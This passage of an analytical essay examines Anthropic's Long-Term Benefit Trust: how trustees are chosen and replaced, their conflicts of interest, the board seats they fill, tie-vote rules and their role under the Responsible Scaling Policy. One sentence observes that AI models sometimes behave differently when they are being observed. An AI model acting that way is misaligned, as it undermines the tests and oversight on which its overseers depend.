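But this explains only two of the five appointments. Many people could run a nonprofit, read a trial or manage a crisis, and Anthropic could have given the other three seats to a former nuclear regulator, an air accident investigator or a judge with no tie to GiveWell. Perhaps the founders trusted people who reasoned about doing good as they did. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* points out that Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to donate part of one's income, and wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog. Such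 trust would be an understandable reason for choosing Bahl, Shah and Robinson, but choosing people this way can also create a closed circle, even if no one intends it.

Critics can point to the ties between Open Philanthropy and the board that made the choice. One of the four directors worked for Open Philanthropy, another was married to its co-founder, Karnofsky, and a third was Karnofsky's brother-in-law and had himself advised the funder. Only Razavi had no known connection. Karnofsky announced on the Open Philanthropy website that he would stay on as Director of AI Strategy after stepping down as co-chief executive. None of this is improper for a private company, but Anthropic's 2023 announcement gave only the trustees' current jobs, so a reader new to the field would not have known about most of these links. Anthropic later played them down further when Daniela Amodei told Wired that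 effective altruism was "a bit of an outdated term", which prompted the complaint about candour in the forum post.

The ban on equity doesn't cover indirect financial interests. A trustee who owns no shares can still run a charity that will be richer if Anthropic does well. Moskovitz, whose money supported several of the trustees' institutions, was an Anthropic investor, and the post reports that the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their equity. In the comments under the post, a user called Jason argued that a movement has a conflict of interest if it believes its allies hold vast wealth in one company and hopes they will spend it on the movement's causes. People may soften their criticism of the company even if no donor asks them to. There is no public evidence that any trustee acted on this interest, and a pledge to charity in general is not a promise to any one of them. But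 the worry is reasonable for Robinson and Bahl, whose organisations depended heavily on this group of donors.

The best counterargument is that Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, both members of OpenAI's board, voted to fire Sam Altman in November 2023 despite the enormous commercial cost. McCauley was on the board of Effective Ventures' British charity when Robinson took over the American one, and Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy before Matheny's CSET hired her. People from this network were evidently capable of acting against a powerful chief executive. Not everyone in the network likes Anthropic, either. One of the company's own employees commented under the forum post that much of the strongest opposition to it also comes from people associated with EA.

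However, Amodei was a member of their circle, unlike Altman. The OpenAI vote shows that people with these ties would confront an outsider, which is easier than confronting a friend. The vote may not have had much to do with the network. Adam D'Angelo, a director with no known link to EA, also voted to remove Altman, which another commenter took as a sign that Altman's conduct was reason enough.

In *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), Delaware's Supreme Court doubted that a director of the games company Zynga could impartially consider a lawsuit against its controlling stockholder, because she and her husband owned a private plane with him. The judges thought that people who share a plane are probably close friends. The case does not govern the trustees, who aren't directors, but it is a useful yardstick for their independence. Bahl would very likely pass, since a grant to her charity from a funder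 with friends at Anthropic is a distant connection. Christiano might fail, because he had shared a house with the chief executive and written several papers with him.

Anthropic had a more specific problem than a trust full of effective altruists, because the trustee best able to challenge its researchers on a technical question was also the one closest to Dario Amodei. Someone with the same knowledge who didn't know Amodei would have been better, but few such people existed in 2023, and many of them worked for Anthropic's competitors.

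## How trustees are replaced and how the membership changed

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, but the trustees choose their own successors. Many universities and charities have boards that work this way, and the usual worry is that members keep picking people like themselves. Anthropic's trustees instead picked people with different backgrounds from their own. By the end of 2026, Neil Buddy Shah was the only trustee who had worked in an effective-altruist institution, and no trustee had made a career in AI safety.

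### The rules for choosing and keeping trustees

Trustees serve one-year terms and vote on new members, according to Anthropic's September 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. When Richard Fontaine became a trustee in June 2025, Anthropic added that the trustees select new members "in consultation with Anthropic". It is unclear whether the rule had changed or Anthropic was only describing it more fully.

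Fontaine's statement suggests that consultation included talks with two executives he was going to help oversee. He said his conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei and the trust's team had made clear to him that Anthropic took the challenges of AI seriously.

Consulting the company's leaders about candidates is to be expected. A candidate needs to know whether those leaders will listen, and trustees who can't get on with them will probably learn less about what the company is doing. But consultation also lets Anthropic object to an awkward candidate before the name becomes public. Neither the company nor the trust has published a shortlist, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has ever done so.

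A one-year term is short for a body that is meant to take the long view. Governors of the US Federal Reserve have a full term of fourteen years, partly so that they can make unpopular decisions without worrying about reappointment. If the sitting trustees also vote on renewals, as the 2023 rule suggests, a trustee who annoys the others could lose their seat within a year, and when the trust has only three members this might take just two votes. A short term also lets the trustees part quietly with a colleague who has stopped doing the work. In practice, trustees have stayed longer. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson served for more than two years, and Shah has served for more than three.

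The ban on equity and profit shares still applied when Ben Bernanke joined in July 2026, according to Anthropic's announcement of his appointment. The company's announcements of new trustees omit their pay, how a trustee can be removed mid-term, and what trustees must do about a conflict of interest. Pay matters because a large fee would also give trustees a financial reason to stay on good terms with whoever decides on renewals.

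Those are matters for the trust agreement. While the agreement was still private, loops pointed out that it might contain further rules on selecting trustees. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's provisions as undisclosed.

Four days later Anthropic filed its papers for the public offering. Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 were the trust and founder agreements, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026), so investors could look up the trustees' terms about three weeks before the shares began trading. The cover of the prospectus is much vaguer. Anthropic wrote there that the trust "is intended to operate as" an independent body of financially disinterested trustees, which doesn't guarantee that it will.

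### Departures and appointments since 2023

| Date | Change | Trustees afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic announces Matheny, Bahl, Shah, Christiano and Robinson | 5 |
| December 2023 | Jason Matheny leaves | 4 |
| April 2024 | Paul Christiano leaves | 3 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | 4 |
| 21 January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins; Anthropic announces that Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson have left | 3 |
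| 9 July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | 4 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves to work for Anthropic | 3 |
| 21 October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | 4 |

Matheny and Christiano both left because of their other work. In a note it later added to its 2023 announcement, Anthropic attributed Matheny's departure to RAND's policy work. In the month he left, Politico reported that RAND had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI, which included reporting requirements for developers of the largest models. Anthropic did not say whether that report influenced his decision.

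Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, which signed an agreement with Anthropic in August 2024 that gave the institute access to the company's models before and after release. Testing those models for the government while serving on the body that elects Anthropic's directors would have been a conflict of interest.

These were good reasons to leave, but they point to a lasting difficulty in recruiting trustees. Someone who knows a lot about AI safety will usually be advising governments on AI, testing models or working for a lab, which can all conflict with a seat on the trust. A retired central banker or an astrophysicist has far fewer such conflicts. Stricter rules on conflicts will therefore make it harder for the trust to keep the people who know most about the risks.

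Anthropic drew little attention to either departure. People who followed the company closely learned of them only around the end of May 2024, about five months after Matheny left. Both seats stayed empty until Fontaine took one a year and a half after Matheny's departure, leaving Shah, Bahl and Robinson as the only trustees in the meantime. The trust's first two directors, Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings, joined the board during that period.

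The trust has not had five members since December 2023, and for about 22 of the following 36 months it had only three. Vacancies do not take away the trust's right to elect directors, but they leave fewer people to do the work and give each remaining trustee more power. Vacancies this long also make it hard to believe that the trustees always treated filling the seats as urgent, although finding someone suitable without a conflict of interest may have taken time.

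Less is known about why Bahl and Robinson left. Anthropic (2026) said in January that they had "concluded their terms", but didn't give a date or say whether they had wanted to continue. Both praised the company's leaders when they left. Robinson was still running the Centre for Effective Altruism, so a change of job doesn't explain his departure. There is no public evidence that anyone pushed him out, though his presence on the trust may have become awkward, because Anthropic had by then been publicly distancing itself from effective altruism and he led the movement's best-known organisation.

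Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and won the Nobel Prize in economics for his research on banks and financial crises. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, called him a rare institutional heavyweight for a structure that critics still questioned. Kahn reported that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft of its share offering in June, a month before Bernanke joined, and Stubbs's appointment came five days before the public version. Their prestige was useful at that moment because a famous economist and a senior Harvard scientist would reassure investors who had never heard of the trust, whether or not the trustees chose them for that reason.

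Stubbs took one of two empty seats, and Cuéllar's old seat remained open. Anthropic's *Announcements* page listed no new trustee between 28 October and 10 November, the day the company began presenting its offering to investors. No later appointment to the fifth seat is publicly known.

### Counting the seats

The table below puts each trustee in only one column. A technical safety researcher is someone who has done research on making AI systems safe. The second column is for other trustees who have worked at an institution that belongs to effective altruism or had close links to it. Leading a charity that only received money from such an institution doesn't count.

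| Date | Technical safety researchers | Others who worked in EA-linked institutions | Everyone else | Empty seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1 (Christiano) | 3 (Matheny, Shah, Robinson) | 1 (Bahl) | 0 |
| Mid-2024 | 0 | 2 (Shah, Robinson) | 1 (Bahl) | 2 |
| End of January 2026 | 0 | 1 (Shah) | 2 (Fontaine, Cuéllar) | 2 |
| Early December 2026 | 0 | 1 (Shah) | 3 (Fontaine, Bernanke, Stubbs) | 1 |

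Shah is the hardest trustee to classify. He is counted here as EA-linked because he worked at GiveWell, but GiveWell works mainly on global health, and he has spent most of his career in that field. Moving him to the "everyone else" column would leave no EA-linked trustees from January 2026.

If the test were looser and money from GiveWell or Open Philanthropy were enough to link a trustee to the movement, all five of the first trustees would count. So would Fontaine, because Open Philanthropy has funded work at the Center for a New American Security, the Washington think tank he runs. At least two of the four trustees in December 2026 would then have a link, though such funding is weak evidence of Fontaine's or Matheny's views.

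The movement's share fell on either test, and members of the movement helped bring this about. When the trust elected Fontaine, its only members were Shah, Bahl and Robinson, all from the original five. Shah is the only person who was on the trust for all four later appointments. Investors did not force the change through any formal power over the choice of trustees, but it's impossible to know how much Anthropic's advice influenced the trust's decisions.

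The trust lost its technical expertise earlier and more abruptly than its effective-altruist members. It had none left after Christiano's departure in April 2024, when most of the remaining trustees still had effective-altruist backgrounds. Bahl and Robinson had no known expertise in AI safety, so their departure in 2026 did not make the trust any worse at checking technical claims. But it may have left fewer trustees who had thought about AI as a possible catastrophe before they joined, since people who have spent years around effective altruism are more likely to have done so.

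### From trustee to executive

Cuéllar knew more about AI policy than most of the people who have sat on the trust. He had been a justice of the Supreme Court of California and was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. He had also helped lead, with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a working group that advised California on the most advanced AI models. He joined the trust on 21 January 2026. Dastin (2026) reported in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* that Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer on 4 August.

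Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*, described a company dealing with a Pentagon blacklist and fights over export controls. Anthropic needed someone who could represent it to governments, and Cuéllar's background in "law, governance, and international affairs", which Shah had praised in January, suited him to the job. But a head of global affairs has to argue the company's case, while a trustee is supposed to ask whether the company is living up to its mission.

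Cuéllar probably didn't join the trust with this job in mind. When he became a trustee, he had already announced that he would leave Carnegie in July and return to Stanford to lead a research centre and a scholarship programme. He gave up his seat when he joined the company, so he was never a trustee and an executive at the same time.

The timing is still uncomfortable, because Cuéllar may well have been discussing his new job at Anthropic while he was helping to choose a trustee who would oversee the company. He was a trustee on 9 July, when Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, and his new job became public 26 days later. Companies usually take weeks or months to recruit a senior executive. There is no public account of when the talks began or whether he stepped back from the trust's business once they had.

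Other professions have rules for this situation. US federal officials generally may not work on a matter that affects a company they are negotiating a job with. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. Anthropic's announcements about the trust mention no similar restriction. Cuéllar moved from the trust to the company within weeks at most, so either he faced no substantial waiting period or someone waived it.

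Cuéllar's move exposes a gap in the ban on equity. A trustee can't own Anthropic shares but can hope for a job there that comes with them, as senior jobs at technology companies usually do. Kahn put Anthropic's value at $965 billion after a funding round in May 2026, so a grant of 0.001% of the company would have been worth nearly $10 million. Cuéllar may have received much more or much less, but the prospect of such a grant could influence even a trustee who never gets one.

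A trustee who wanted a job at Anthropic could become less useful without doing anything improper. They might be slightly slower to criticise the chief executive or readier to give a struggling director another year, which would look like ordinary tact to outsiders. The temptation is probably weak for Bernanke, who is in his seventies and has already held one of the most powerful jobs in the world. It would be stronger for a mid-career policy specialist, and perhaps strongest for an AI safety researcher, because Anthropic is one of the main employers in that field.

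Nine people have served as trustees and five have left. Cuéllar is the only one of the five known to have gone to work for Anthropic, so his move doesn't establish a pattern. He might do some good there by bringing a trustee's view of the public interest to the company's dealings with governments. But he had a say in electing a majority of the board and now works for the executives whom that board supervises. Anthropic could remove most of the problem by promising not to hire trustees for a year or two after they leave. The promise would barely limit its recruiting, since it can hire from almost anywhere else.

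### Safety expertise or breadth

Two days after Anthropic filed its prospectus, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in a long newsletter post, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the trust still looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". He expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to run it afterwards. If he is right, the trustees' lack of safety expertise may matter more in ten years than it does now, because the founders, several of whom are AI safety researchers, would no longer be there to make up for it.

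Anthropic's description of the trustees supports the complaint. On the cover of the prospectus, it listed their expertise as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, the same four fields in the same order as in the 2023 announcement. The list was accurate when Christiano was a trustee. By October 2026, Fontaine could represent national security, Bernanke public policy and Shah social enterprise, but nobody on the trust had a career in AI safety. Anthropic described only what the trust is "intended" to be, but an investor could easily read the sentence as a description of the people then serving.

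One argument for choosing trustees from a range of fields is that AI could go wrong in many ways. When Fontaine joined, Anthropic argued that AI would reshape global health, international security and democratic institutions, so the trust should include people who understand them. A machine learning researcher may know very little about how a government would react to the theft of a powerful model. Fontaine has worked at the National Security Council, in the State Department and in Congress, and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon.

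Daniela Amodei made a similar argument for Bernanke, saying that his judgment would help Anthropic anticipate how AI affects workers and economies. His experience may also be relevant to a catastrophe, because he saw an industry take on risks that its own experts and its regulators both underestimated. In March 2007 he told Congress that the damage from subprime mortgages seemed "likely to be contained", and the following year he was fighting the worst financial crisis since the 1930s.

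Bernanke's role goes beyond oversight, since Anthropic said he would also "lend his insight" to its economic research. This may improve the research, but it means he would contribute to some of the work he is supposed to judge from outside. If he helped with an optimistic Anthropic study of AI's effect on jobs, he would be badly placed to tell the board that the study was wrong.

Stubbs comes closest to filling the gap that Christiano left. He was on one of the teams that discovered in the 1990s that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and he later led a project that gathered more evidence on the cause. He is a member of JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government on defence and technology. Kahn also mentions Stubbs's recent writing on how to keep research reproducible when AI models give different answers to the same question. With this record, he should be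 good at noticing when a company has drawn a strong conclusion from weak measurements.

That would help with much of the safety evidence, which consists largely of test results and statistics. But AI models, unlike supernovae, sometimes behave differently when they are being observed. Stubbs could learn to allow for this and could ask specialists for help. He would still need others' advice about which specialists to trust, and many of them work for Anthropic.

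The new trustees have also said little publicly about the dangers that led to the trust's creation. Fontaine mentioned security, jobs and human interactions, Cuéllar mentioned democratic institutions, and Bernanke spoke of an enormous range of outcomes, but none of them mentioned people losing control of AI in the statements released with their appointments. A few sentences in a press release are weak evidence of someone's views, but Christiano had published his estimate of the chance of an AI takeover before he joined, and outsiders know much less about how seriously his successors take that risk.

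Breadth is a good reason to have an economist, a security specialist and a physicist on the trust, but it doesn't justify having no safety researcher. At least one of the five seats has been empty since December 2023, so the trustees could have added someone with Christiano's knowledge without losing any breadth. Conflicts of interest make the search harder, but some university researchers study dangerous behaviour in AI models without working for a lab or a government. Neither the trust nor Anthropic has said that the trust has approached any of them.

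## How the trust elects and removes directors

By early December 2026 the trustees had apparently elected four directors: two technology entrepreneurs, a former White House official and the head of a drug company. None had made a career in AI safety, though electing directors with that expertise could have made up for the trustees' own lack of it.

### What the Class T stock can do

Only Class T stock carries votes for the trust's board seats, so nobody can outvote the trustees by buying ordinary shares. The trust held 1,000 Class T shares until September 2026, when Anthropic merged them into one, according to loops. This didn't change the trust's power, because Class T votes as a separate class.

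The trustees can also remove a Class T director quickly. Delaware law lets stockholders act by signing a written consent instead of holding a meeting, unless the company's charter forbids it. A body that owns a whole class of stock could therefore, in principle, dismiss a director and elect another on the same day.

These powers have some limits. Anthropic wrote in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a revised prospectus dated 2 November, that the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove these directors. Employees vote on some of the trust's choices. loops also thought a voting agreement, still private in October, might require the trust to choose directors in a particular way.

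The trust's power to remove directors could weaken once most of the co-founders have left and their special voting stock is gone. At that point, KSL reported, Anthropic will divide its board into three groups with three-year terms. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove directors on such a board only for cause, which usually means serious misconduct. Unless the charter makes an exception for Class T directors, the trustees might have to wait up to three years to replace one who had merely disappointed them. Most of the founders would also no longer be there to keep the company to its mission.

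### From one seat to a majority

Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the board "within 4 years", but did not publish the time and funding milestones. Zach Stein-Perlman obtained the charter from the state of Delaware in mid-2024 and described it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Under the charter, the trust was to gain its majority on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total, whichever came first.

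Anthropic reached the funding milestone before the deadline, which gave the trust its majority two and a half years early. Time reported in May 2024 that the trust's one seat out of five would become two in July and three in November. The board must have recorded the $6 billion eight months before November, in about March 2024, which was ten months after Anthropic created the Class T stock.

Linking the trust's power to funding made sense, because a company that takes billions from investors comes under more pressure to earn a return. But the rule left the board some discretion over timing, since the eight months began when the directors themselves found that the company had raised enough.

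Stockholders kept the other two seats, one for holders of voting common stock and one for a group of preferred investors, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Anthropic later enlarged the board to seven. By October 2026, the trust had four seats, common stockholders had two and preferred investors had one.

Under an earlier version of the charter, a majority of the board was not always enough to make a decision. The charter referred to a private agreement with investors that listed certain matters, and these could require the vote of either the preferred investors' director or 61% of the directors then serving. Three Class T directors on a board of five (60%) would have fallen just short of that threshold, as would four on a board of seven. It is not known whether the list included dismissing the chief executive. According to loops, the September 2026 charter no longer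 contained this rule, though the private agreement probably still gave the investors' director some powers.

### How quickly the trust filled its seats

The trust gained the right to fill board seats much faster than it filled them. The table below counts Chris Liddell as the trust's choice, which is likely but not certain.

| Date | Event | Seats the trust could fill | Its chosen directors then serving |
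|---|---|---|---|
| Late May 2024 | Jay Kreps joins | 1 of 5 | 1 |
| July 2024 | The trust gains a second seat | 2 of 5 | 1 |
| November 2024 | The trust gains a third seat | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings joins | 3 of 5 | 2 |
| 13 February 2026 | Chris Liddell joins | At least 3 | 3 |
| 14 April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan joins | 4 of 7 | 4 |
| 22 May 2026 | Jay Kreps resigns | 4 of 7 | 3 |

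The trust took about ten months to use its right to a second director and fifteen to use its right to a third. The first appointment may also have been late. The committee that preceded the trust was due to elect a director in 2023, but Kreps joined only in May 2024. Anthropic announced his appointment soon after Stein-Perlman asked in a post whether the trust had elected anyone. One commenter was about 75% confident that Anthropic had missed its schedule and was trying to avoid bad publicity. Another thought the timing was probably a coincidence. Nobody produced evidence for either view.

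In a later forum discussion, a commenter with about ten years' experience on nonprofit boards and similar bodies defended the trust. He argued that the charter set dates from which the trust could elect directors but no deadline for doing so, and that it was reasonable to spend a few months looking for the right person. Another participant pointed out that a careful body might keep a list of people it could appoint in an emergency while it waited for a better candidate to leave a conflicting job. The critic they were answering replied that the delays had lasted much longer than a few months.

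The defenders are right that the trust doesn't lose a seat by leaving it empty. But a director who joins during a crisis knows few of the executives, hasn't followed the earlier safety decisions and will struggle to tell which assurances to believe. Joining a year earlier would have given the director time to learn these things.

Anthropic kept its promise to let the trust choose a majority of the board, and did so ahead of schedule. Still, when Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, asked in 2026 whether the trust really elected most of the board, his own answer was "Kinda." The trust's chosen directors became a majority on 14 April and lost that majority when Kreps left on 22 May. Unless the trust has since made an appointment that is not publicly known, its directors have been in the majority for a total of 38 days.

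### The directors it chose

In its announcements, Anthropic credited the trust with appointing Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings to the board. Kreps co-founded Confluent, which makes software for handling streams of data, and was running it when he joined. Hastings co-founded Netflix and had earlier been a director of Microsoft and Facebook. KSL describes him as Anthropic's lead independent director, who usually speaks for the directors who don't work for the company.

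Vas Narasimhan, a doctor by training, is the chief executive of the Swiss drug company Novartis. His experience is probably the closest to the decisions the trust was designed to influence, because a drug company must persuade a regulator that a product is safe before selling it. Anthropic said the trust had appointed him and that the trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board.

Chris Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, and later a deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House. Anthropic did not mention the trust when it announced his appointment. Kingston first inferred that the trust must have chosen him, since the majority announced in April required four appointees on a board of seven. He changed his mind after Stein-Perlman suggested, in the comments on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, that Anthropic was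 instead counting its president, Daniela Amodei, toward that majority. Stein-Perlman believed the trust had gained the right in November 2024 to fill her seat but had never replaced her.

Stein-Perlman is probably right about the seat. When Hastings joined the board in May 2025, the trust could fill three of the five seats and common stockholders only one, yet both Amodeis were directors. One of them must have held a seat that the trust could have given to someone else.

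But Anthropic was probably not counting Daniela Amodei among the trust's directors in April 2026. If it had been, the trust would already have had a majority a year earlier, with her, Kreps and Hastings, and Anthropic would have had less reason to announce one when Narasimhan joined. By October, loops placed both Amodeis in the common stockholders' two seats, which left Liddell as the trust's choice by elimination. A majority that depended on Daniela Amodei, who is the company's president and the chief executive's sister, would have provided very little outside oversight.

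Common stockholders elected Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, and Daniela Amodei, who had overseen safety and policy at OpenAI. Preferred investors elected Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital.

Before the trust chose its first director, the board had one outside director from the safety community, Luke Muehlhauser. Anthropic announced his departure together with Kreps's arrival, but said the two were separate and that he wanted to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. The board still had some safety expertise, since Dario Amodei had worked on AI safety for years, but it no longer had an outsider who knew the subject well enough to challenge him.

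One commenter wished that someone focused on safety had replaced Muehlhauser, and thought Open Philanthropy could probably have filled the seat until the trust did. It is understandable that the early investors didn't name a successor, who might have served only until July, when the trust gained its second seat. It is harder to see why the trust chose nobody focused on safety for any of its later appointments.

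The trustees may have thought that a company preparing to go public needed directors who had run large businesses. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan all had relevant experience, and those three would probably have been enough, so the fourth seat could have gone to a safety researcher. In October 2026, according to KSL, Narasimhan and Liddell were the only members of the board's safety and risk committee. They could question executives about testing and risk controls, but neither had the background to find a technical flaw in the tests himself.

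### Three against three in October 2026

When loops described the board on 7 October 2026, the trust had not replaced Kreps, who had left four and a half months earlier. The board then had three Class T directors (Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan) and three others (the two Amodeis and Razavi). If a vote tied, the charter gave the chief executive a second vote, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

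If the three Class T directors had proposed another month of tests before a model's release and the other three directors had voted against it, the proposal would have failed even without Dario Amodei's second vote, because a tied motion normally fails. It would have passed by four votes to three if the empty Class T seat had been filled by someone who supported the proposal.

The tie rule matters more when the executives need the board's approval. If they had asked the board to approve a large contract for computing power and the directors had split the same way, the tie would normally have blocked the deal. With Amodei's second vote, the board would have approved it four to three. The trust's directors could therefore neither pass nor block a measure without persuading someone from the other side.

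Amodei could not have used his second vote on a proposal to dismiss him, because he would have had an obvious conflict of interest. A three-three tie would still have kept him in his job, since the motion would have failed. But if he had stayed out of the meeting for that vote, the Class T directors could have removed him by three votes to two.

There is no public evidence that the board has ever divided like this. Amodei might well support a delay that Liddell opposed, and most boards settle disagreements before they vote. But the trust exists for the rare occasions when directors can't agree, and an empty seat could matter a great deal then.

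The trustees could have ended this situation at any time by electing someone, and loops urged them to. They may have had trouble finding a candidate. A director who joined just before the offering would have shared legal responsibility for the accuracy of the prospectus, and senior technology executives often have business ties that conflict with serving on the board. loops presumed that Kreps had left because of a conflict of interest.

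No successor to Kreps is publicly known. Anthropic announced no new director between 28 October and the start of its investor presentations on 10 November. In the November prospectus, Anthropic stated that the Class T directors "will constitute a majority of the authorized members" of its board. "Authorized" refers to the number of seats, including empty ones, so the statement can be accurate even when the trust's directors cannot outvote the rest of the board, as was the case in October.

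It is also uncertain whether the tie rule survived the public offering. loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again just before selling the shares, and the company did plan to create new classes of stock then. The prospectus cover explains how each class votes but doesn't mention tied board votes.

### Electing a board and directing it

Class T directors owe the same duties as the rest of the board, so the trustees would not control four votes even with every seat filled. In *Phillips v. Insituform* (1987), Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors elected by a special class of stock owe no special duty to that class. Class T directors who voted for a delay only because the trustees asked for it would be failing in their duties.

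Many stockholders control the directors they elect, but by means other than the vote itself. A parent company usually fills a subsidiary's board with its own managers, who know what their employer wants. Razavi works for an investor in Anthropic, so she has a professional reason to consider its interests, even though her duties as a director are to Anthropic as a whole.

The trust has no such hold over its directors. Hastings is a billionaire, and Narasimhan runs one of the world's largest drug companies. Losing a seat on Anthropic's board might embarrass them, but it would not end their careers. This makes them harder for both Anthropic's executives and the trustees to pressure.

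Trustees who dislike a decision can try to persuade the directors, replace one of them, or decline to re-elect one when the term ends. Persuasion is quick and easy to try, but a director may still disagree. Declining to re-elect a director doesn't change the decision currently before the board. Removal is faster, but trustees who dismissed a director over one vote would find it harder to recruit the next one, because few people with good reputations want a seat they can keep only by agreeing with the trustees.

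Anthropic wanted the board to make the big decisions. Directors see more of the company than trustees do and can question executives in person, so they will sometimes be right when the trustees are wrong. The arrangement also protects Anthropic if the trust comes under the influence of a few people with a narrow agenda.

### A disputed release, step by step

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model, and a competitor has just released a better one than Anthropic sells. Tests suggest Anthropic's new model probably can't help a novice make a biological weapon, but some of the researchers think the testers stopped too early. Amodei wants to release the model in two weeks.

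The trustees first have to learn of the disagreement. The charter requires advance notice of certain major actions, but they would also need to hear about the researchers' doubts, which might not appear in a summary of the test results.

If the trustees are worried, they can call the Class T directors, who have powers the trustees lack. Delaware law gives directors a right to inspect company records for purposes related to their position. Narasimhan and Liddell could take the matter to the safety and risk committee, ask to meet the dissenting researchers and bring in an outside expert. With two weeks to go, this is probably the trustees' best chance of changing the outcome. Amodei might agree to a delay because he would not want two directors on record as objecting if something later went wrong.

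If he doesn't agree, the directors can ask for a board vote. On a full board, four Class T directors could order a delay even if the other three objected. On the October 2026 board, they would have needed a vote from Razavi or one of the Amodeis.

The trustees have a harder problem if a Class T director reads the evidence and sides with Amodei. Narasimhan, for example, might conclude that the tests were good enough and that falling behind would hurt Anthropic's safety research. The trustees might think he was wrong, but he would have done what a director is supposed to do. To overrule him, they would have to agree to dismiss him, find a willing replacement and elect that person, all before the release. The four trustees could also split two against two.

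The replacement could not simply promise to vote for a delay. Directors have to inform themselves before they decide, and one who had accepted the seat on condition of voting a certain way would give a strong argument to any stockholder who later sued. The new director would need at least a few days to read the test results and talk to the researchers, and might then agree with Narasimhan.

If the trustees manage all this and the board orders a delay, Amodei would probably comply, since he helped design the arrangement and defying his own board would be a drastic step. If he refused, the directors could dismiss him, but they would remember that OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and failed to keep him out. Stokel-Walker recalls that employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and most of the directors who had removed Altman soon left the board. Anthropic's directors would have to convince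 the staff as well as win the vote, which would be much easier if the company's own researchers shared their concerns.

The trustees might also act after the release. Anthropic runs Claude on servers that it or its cloud partners control, so a new board could withdraw a model or restrict who may use it. Withdrawing the model would prevent further misuse but could not undo harm already done, and by then paying customers might depend on the product.

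The process is better suited to a disagreement that lasts for months. If the trustees concluded that Anthropic kept cutting its tests short, they could discuss this with the directors over several releases, decline to re-elect those who saw no problem, and look for someone who understood the tests. Some trustees may be willing to do this. Kingston mentions that Ben Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. But in 2026 the trustees left a seat empty for months when they could have given it to someone who understood the tests.

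## What the trust is told and consulted on

Trustees can press a director to act on a problem only if they hear about it in time. Anthropic's charter entitles them to advance notice of some decisions, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) gives them a role in assessing catastrophic risks, and a separate agreement lets them ask the company for information. In one situation they can also refuse to approve a safety report, which is the closest thing to a veto over Anthropic's conduct that they are publicly known to have.

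### Advance notice

Under the charter, the trustees must be told in advance about certain key actions by the board that may materially affect Anthropic's business or organisation, according to Morley and colleagues. Two examples from the September 2026 charter, according to loops, are transferring a sufficiently capable AI model and transferring a majority of the shares. loops does not specify how capable the model must be or how much notice the trustees get.

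From July 2024, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* required the company to give the trust five calendar days' notice before selling or transferring stock with at least 50% of the total votes. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a threshold of 2%, though he admitted he didn't know what this would cost the company. As worded, the rule let Anthropic sell a stake with 40% of the votes without warning the trust. Anthropic could also sell any amount of non-voting stock to a business partner without notice, however dependent on the partner this made it.

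Five days gives the trustees time for an emergency meeting but not for much of an investigation, especially if the period includes a weekend. They could read the contract, question Dario Amodei and press the Class T directors to stop the transfer, and loops presumes the notice is meant for this.

A board normally has to approve a large issue of stock, so the Class T directors would usually know about it well before the trustees' five days began. The notice therefore helps most when the trust has few directors or inattentive ones. When the rule took effect, the trust had one director on a board of five.

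Early warning matters more when Anthropic transfers a model, because whoever receives the weights can copy them, and a new board could not get the copies back. But customers who pay to use Claude don't receive its weights, so this right probably doesn't cover an ordinary release, which is the decision the founders had in mind when they designed the trust.

### Reports on catastrophic risk

The trust has a larger role under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version of which, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. The policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on what its models can do, how well its safeguards work and whether the benefits justify the remaining risks. Staff draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then approve it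 and decide whether development and release can go ahead.

Anthropic normally sends the trustees the report only after this decision. It promises to share the report promptly with them and the board, along with the internal feedback. The feedback may be the most useful part for trustees who aren't machine learning researchers, because it can show them where the company's experts disagreed. The trustees can object at this stage, but the policy gives them no power to reverse the decision.

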